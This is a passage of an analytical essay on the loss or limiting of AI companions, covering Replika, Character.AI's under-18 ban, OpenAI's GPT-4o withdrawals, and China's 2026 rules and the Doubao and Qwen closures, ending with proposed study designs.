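*Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that removing the feature led users to feel that their companion was no longer the same individual, which the paper calls identity discontinuity. The more strongly people felt this, the more they mourned the old companion and the less they valued the new one. Experiments with other participants produced the same pattern. Replika users also reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

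Luka's content filter changed who the companion seemed to be, although its memory remained intact, which helps explain why the filter could feel like a bereavement. Luka did not limit how long people could talk to the companion, so their grief is weak evidence against a daily cap that leaves the character unchanged.

In late March 2023, Luka let people who had joined before 1 February switch back to the earlier version. That was kind to those who were grieving, but it meant nobody could find out whether their distress would have faded. Luka didn't publish the number who switched back, which would be a useful measure of how many people really minded.

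### Character.AI and its teenage users

Character.AI imposed its own limits in stages. In December 2024 it announced a notice that would appear after an hour-long session. Adults would have more freedom to adjust the notice than teenagers. On 29 October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, it would limit their chats to two hours a day and lower the limit as the date approached.

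Teenagers therefore had 27 days' notice and a gradual reduction before the end. Afterwards, they could still read their old chats and make videos and stories with the characters. In an interview with The Verge, reproduced in techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*, the company's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, acknowledged that people spent much less time on those features than on chatting.

A two-hour cap affects only heavy users. Huxiu's *字节阿里旗下豆包千问下架智能体 用户虚拟伴侣面临断连* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Character.AI's American users average 75 to 80 minutes a day. If teenagers were similar, the first stage of the taper would not have affected most of them. The later, lower caps would have had more effect, but the company did not specify them in its announcement.

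Character.AI's age limit drew praise from child-safety advocates, but also doubts about how the company would check ages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Teenagers were unhappy, according to Jones's *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*. Meetali Jain, a lawyer who represents families suing the company, told Fortune (2025) that the company hadn't addressed the possible psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had become dependent. She also complained that the features behind the dependence remained for adults.

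Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the state for a public service announcement because she feared that some teenagers might harm themselves when they lost their chats, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. The company replied that it had consulted experts in teenagers' online safety, announced the change widely, and given young users lists of other forums and mental health resources. Users can easily ignore such lists, but most companies have offered less help than that.

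Character.AI has published no results from the taper or the earlier hourly notice. Designers could have learned a lot from the taper, because the company had daily usage data for every account and could have asked teenagers how they were coping at each stage.

The available usage figures are hard to interpret. Anand said that fewer than 10% of users gave an age under 18, that the company didn't know the real share, and that the number of minors had fallen as it introduced restrictions earlier in 2025. Some of those teenagers may have left, but others may have opened new accounts with a false birth date, which would look the same in the company's figures.

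By October 2026, Character.AI had about 12 million monthly users, according to a Reuters figure cited in ifanr's *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026). De Freitas had earlier put the number at 28 million. Even if both sources counted users the same way, the ban for minors could explain little of the 16 million drop. If 10% of the 28 million users were minors, losing all of them would account for only 2.8 million.

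Character.AI filed for bankruptcy that month. In its court filing, the company blamed its legal costs but also said that the business would have been unsustainable even without them, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026). The bankruptcy therefore doesn't prove that protecting teenagers ruins a companion business.

Adults could also lose their companions because of the bankruptcy. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it would wind down the platform if it couldn't find a buyer willing to keep it running. It expected to finish the sale by early December. In the meantime, people could keep chatting, download their data or delete their accounts, and the announcement linked to support resources.

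### GPT-4o, withdrawn twice

OpenAI twice withdrew GPT-4o, a model that many people found unusually warm. It gave different amounts of notice each time, so it is tempting to compare them.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Users complained immediately, and OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days. Sam Altman wrote that suddenly withdrawing a model people relied on in their work had been a mistake.

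OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for the second time on 13 February 2026, after 15 days' notice. In its announcement, it said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It also pointed to settings in newer models that let people adjust the models' warmth and enthusiasm. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI did not reverse the decision.

The 0.1% figure suggests that most people had moved on, but it probably understates how many missed the model in August, because only paying subscribers could get it back and they had to select it themselves. ChatGPT also had hundreds of millions of users by then, so even 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people.

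*“Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human”* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the first protest. Some people had built GPT-4o into their work, while others had become attached to it as a companion. Lai found that the loss of choice was a major reason private disappointment became a campaign about users' rights. People objected to the new model's manner and to not being consulted. This supports the argument about control, but only for people who posted.

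Neither withdrawal was meant to make people chat less, and users kept access to ChatGPT and their chat history. Like the Replika case, this one is mainly about losing a persona. People also become attached to general assistants, so any company that retires a model may need a plan for the users who will miss it.

### China's rules for human-like chatbots

China's government has gone further than any other in limiting AI companions. On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services, which took effect on 15 July. The law firm City-Yuwa has published the full text in Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

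The Measures cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction to the public in China. They exempt customer service, question answering, and tools for work, study or research, unless these involve continuing emotional interaction. A general assistant might therefore be exempt when a user asks it to check a spreadsheet, but covered when the same user talks to it every night about a failing marriage.

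China's rules for AI companion services prohibit companies from pleasing users so excessively that they cause emotional dependence or addiction and damage people's real relationships. Companies also may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users psychologically or induce dependence. These prohibitions protect adults as well as children. After every two hours of continuous use, companies must remind the user to keep track of the time. A summary by Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), presents the reminder as a duty towards users who show signs of dependence, but the full text of the rules applies it to everyone.

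The rules for minors are much stricter. Companies may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner or relative, and they need a parent's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14. They must also provide a minors' mode with time limits, and let parents block particular characters and see a summary of their child's use.

Under the rule on leaving a chat, when a user asks to leave by button, voice or keyword, the service must stop promptly and must not prolong the conversation to keep them from leaving. This closely resembles the clean ending that would replace a manipulative farewell. A reply that tries to hold the user by making them curious would be hard to defend under this rule. California's SB 243 has no equivalent.

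Under the Measures, a company that closes a service must tell users in advance or, if it can't, announce the closure promptly. The Measures set no minimum notice period and require no gradual phase-out, replacement or support for distressed users, so a company could apparently comply with a few days' notice. Users have a separate right to copy or delete their chat records.

Several of these rules changed after the Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) published a draft for comment on 27 December 2025. The table shows the changes that matter most for people trying to limit their use or facing the loss of a companion.

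| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Emotional interaction | Continuing emotional interaction, with listed exemptions |
| Two hours of continuous use | Remind the user to pause | Remind the user to watch the time, every two hours |
| Virtual partners for minors | Allowed with a guardian's consent | Banned |
| Imitating an older user's relatives | Banned | No specific ban |
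| Talk of suicide | A person takes over the conversation | The company intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Chat history | Users can delete it | Users can copy or delete it |
| Leaving a chat | Companion services must stop when asked | All covered services must stop, and may not prolong the chat to prevent it |
| Closing | Advance notice and a public statement, including when a company removes a feature | Advance notice, or a prompt announcement if that is impossible |

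The reminder became weaker because it now tells users to watch the time rather than to take a break. The right to copy chats was new, and it mattered within weeks. Dropping the human takeover may have been sensible. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, cite legal scholar Jeremy Daum's concern that a stranger suddenly appearing in a private conversation could make a crisis worse.

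Jiang (2026), in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*, reports that an official attributed the Measures to concerns about harm to minors, information security and people's health and safety. The official also spoke well of companionship for older people, so the government wasn't trying to abolish companions. Singer and Sheehan add that China has long restricted children's gaming to prevent addiction, and that Chinese policy discussions often cite the case of a Florida teenager who died by suicide after becoming attached to a Character.AI character.

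### Doubao and Qwen close their companions

The Measures let adults have virtual partners, but on 15 July China's two largest AI apps, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, closed the feature that provided them. It had let users create their own characters, including lovers and recreations of dead relatives. Tencent had removed a similar feature from its app Yuanbao at the end of June.

Both companies blamed uncertainty about the rules, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026). Regulators hadn't yet published detailed standards, and it is hard to say when an ordinary chat becomes a continuing emotional one. One proposal that Singer and Sheehan describe would count a dialogue as emotional if it met two of three tests: the system recognised the user's emotions, those emotions affected its replies, and it had a structured empathetic style.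 Many ordinary assistants could meet two of these tests whenever a user was upset.

Government rules clearly determined when ByteDance and Alibaba removed their companions, but the companies may also have had commercial reasons. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that Doubao's notice mentioned only a product adjustment, and quotes an analyst who suggested that the companies wanted to spend less on a feature with little commercial promise. Huxiu reports that at most about 30% of people who use companions for role-play or emotional support return the next day, and that few want to pay.

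The companies had 96 days between the publication of the Measures and the day they took effect. Huxiu dates the announcements to 3 July, which gave users 12 days' notice.

The apps differed in what they let users keep. Qwen's feature closed immediately on 15 July, while Doubao let people view and export their characters' settings and conversations until 15 October. Doubao also directed users to Maoxiang, a ByteDance app devoted to characters. But users couldn't transfer the memory of past conversations along with a character, and some resorted to copying tens of thousands of messages by hand.

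A saved conversation records what a companion said, but it can't produce the companion's next reply. ifanr explains that a character's manner comes from its description, the underlying model, the memory system and the company's safety rules working together. Users noticed a different companion after Luka changed the safety rules and after OpenAI changed the model, while Doubao's users lost all four parts at once.

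### Grief, workarounds and one woman who wanted to move on

Many users were distraught. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes a 24-year-old student named Li who had talked to a character from a video game for more than five hours a day. She said he had pulled her out of a spiral of self-doubt. She could understand ByteDance's legal and business reasons but felt the company had ended her relationship with no regard for what she had put into it.

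ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) reports that some people responded to the closure by uploading their chat histories to other apps to try to revive their partners. Others uninstalled the apps in protest or joined a campaign to complain to the authorities. Lv found users suggesting alternatives meant to keep children out without removing adults' companions, such as checking everyone's real name or charging for access.

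Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* mentions relief among parents whose small children had been using companions heavily. It also notes that smaller companion apps kept running after the large platforms had closed theirs, so users could move to apps that regulators watched less closely.

A woman surnamed Chen had built a Doubao character from her former boyfriend's personality and recordings of his voice, and had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She had hoped it would help her say what she had bottled up, but according to Sixth Tone, the chatting became an addiction and made her cling harder to the past. Her case is relevant to the dispute because she was a good candidate to benefit from an outside limit, if such limits help anyone.

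The closure doesn't seem to have helped her, at least by September. When the character disappeared, she joined a group campaigning for users' rights, moved her data to Maoxiang and paid to recreate her former boyfriend on another platform. None of the copies felt the same, and she said she would gladly pay Doubao to bring the original back. She might still lose interest in the copies by the end of the year, but the reporter spoke to her only a few weeks after the loss, too soon to know.

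### Why these cases don't settle the dispute

None of the four cases had a proper comparison group of similar people who kept their companions, so they can't show how much of users' later distress the change caused.

The most vocal users are also easier to find than typical ones. Doubao's users had created over eight million characters by May 2024, the latest published figure. If each character belonged to a different person and 1% of those people grieved badly, that would be 80,000 people, more than enough to fill every news report and forum thread. The coverage might look much the same if 20% grieved badly. People who benefited from losing a companion, such as those who started going to bed earlier, have little reason to tell a journalist.

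The largest gap in the evidence is that no company in these cases reported what people did on other apps. If an app closes its companions to 100 people who each used them for 90 minutes a day, the use recorded by that app falls by 100%. But if 60 of them spend as much time with a rival and the rest stop, total use falls by only 40%, and the 60 may now have fewer protections.

Sofi expected China's rules to create a natural experiment on whether compulsory interruptions reduce overuse. The closures have partly undermined this experiment because the two largest platforms removed their companions instead of adding reminders to them. Any change among their users in July therefore provides little evidence about the reminders. Maoxiang and the smaller apps could still provide a test.

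The cases show that losing a companion or having it changed can cause real grief, in several countries and with both companion apps and a general assistant. People also try hard to get a lost companion back. It is still unknown how many suffer badly, how long the suffering lasts, and whether anyone ends up better off. The evidence against abrupt, unexplained removal is therefore stronger than the evidence against outside limits in general.

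### Sudden removal compared with a taper

If a company is going to impose a limit, it can still choose how. The table compares what users got in each case.

| Case | Notice | Reduction in stages | What users kept | Other help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, 2023 | None | No | The companion and its history, with changed behaviour | Crisis links from volunteers; the old version returned in March for earlier users |
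| Character.AI, under-18s | 27 days | Yes, from two hours a day | Old chats to read | Lists of other forums and mental health resources |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | None | No | Chat history | The model returned within days for subscribers |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 15 days | No | Chat history | Settings for warmth in newer models |
| Doubao | 12 days | No | Three months to view and export | A route to Maoxiang |
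| Qwen | 12 days | No | Whatever people saved | None reported |

Only Character.AI tried reducing access gradually. In theory, this lets people find other ways to spend their evenings while they can still use the companion on a bad night. A student who gets 60 minutes this week and 30 the next could try calling a friend in the time left over. Nobody has tested whether this works for chatbots.

A taper could also prolong the misery. In the four-week trial of warm and cold chatbots, people's sadness at parting rose most in the final week. Someone watching an allowance shrink may think about the companion more. And if a company believes that its chatbot endangers 15-year-olds, a month of tapering exposes them to another month of danger. The company could remove the dangerous behaviour at once and taper the rest, though Replika's experience suggests that the altered character may upset people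 too.

The case for notice is stronger, because giving notice takes little effort and gives people time to say goodbye, save what they want and arrange to have someone with them. But people have to see it. ABC News describes a woman who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend and never got to say goodbye, although the large companies had announced the closures in early July. A message inside the conversation would be harder to miss than a post on a company's website. The character shouldn't beg not to be shut down, because that would be manipulative and especially cruel.

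Exporting chat history mainly helps people who want a keepsake. A useful export would include the messages, the character's description and its stored memories, in a file people can read without special software. Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that platforms should also give people ways to mourn and to move their characters elsewhere.

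Moving a character to another app is harder to judge because its effect depends on the user. A faithful copy might have prevented most of the harm to Li, who valued her companion, but for Chen, who was trying to get over a man, each new copy was another way to avoid doing so. ByteDance sent everyone to Maoxiang, which served its interest in keeping users. It would have done better to ask people first whether they wanted to continue, take a break or stop, and to offer the move only to those who wanted to continue. An export raises the same difficulty, but it encourages continued use less because users can't chat with a file.

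Help in finding human support is the least developed of these measures. Character.AI's lists are the best example among the four cases, but there is no evidence on whether teenagers used them. For the few people who seem to rely on a companion to get through the day, a company could do more. A few weeks before access ends, it could ask whether they have someone to talk to, and help them draft a message to a relative or make an appointment. Not everyone would want this help, so users should be able to dismiss the offer with one tap.

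Of the options companies have tried, a month's notice with continued access to old chats looks like the safest default for adults, though this judgement rests on a handful of uncontrolled cases. A gradual ending is worth offering as a choice, since users know better than the company whether they would prefer it to stopping all at once.

### Data that would settle it

The companies already hold much of the evidence. Character.AI's ban created a natural comparison, because it took open-ended chat from 17-year-olds and left it to 18-year-olds, who are otherwise much alike. Researchers could compare how the two groups changed:

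effect of the ban = (17-year-olds after − before) − (18-year-olds after − before)

Suppose 17-year-olds' use of all chatbots fell from 80 minutes a day to 50, while 18-year-olds' fell from 82 to 76. The ban would account for 24 minutes of the younger group's drop, and the other six would be due to something that affected both groups. The same subtraction works for sleep, loneliness or distress. The comparison would require users' true ages, and usage data from their phones instead of from Character.AI alone, to include time on rival apps.

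A company planning a closure could learn more by randomly choosing when each person loses access. If everyone is going to lose a feature within three months, some can lose it in the first month and others in the third. During the second month, the people who still have it serve as the comparison group. The company could also randomly assign some people to a taper and others to a fixed end date, with the same notice for both groups. It should exclude anyone in crisis and arrange support before it starts.

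Whichever method they used, researchers would need to ask people before the change whether they had tried and failed to cut down, then follow everyone for at least three months, recording total chatbot use, regret, distress and contact with friends. If outside limits protect people who can't stop, those who had tried and failed should use chatbots less in total, and regret their use less, once any early distress has passed. If the limits mainly do harm, that group should move to other apps and return to their earlier total use, while their distress persists. Researchers could also use the results for contented users to estimate how much the limits harm people who don't need them.

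China's regulators could publish part of this without a new study. Under the Measures, companion services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must report their users' ages and how long people use the service. Monthly usage totals for Maoxiang and its rivals from before and after 15 July would show how much of Doubao's lost use moved to those apps.
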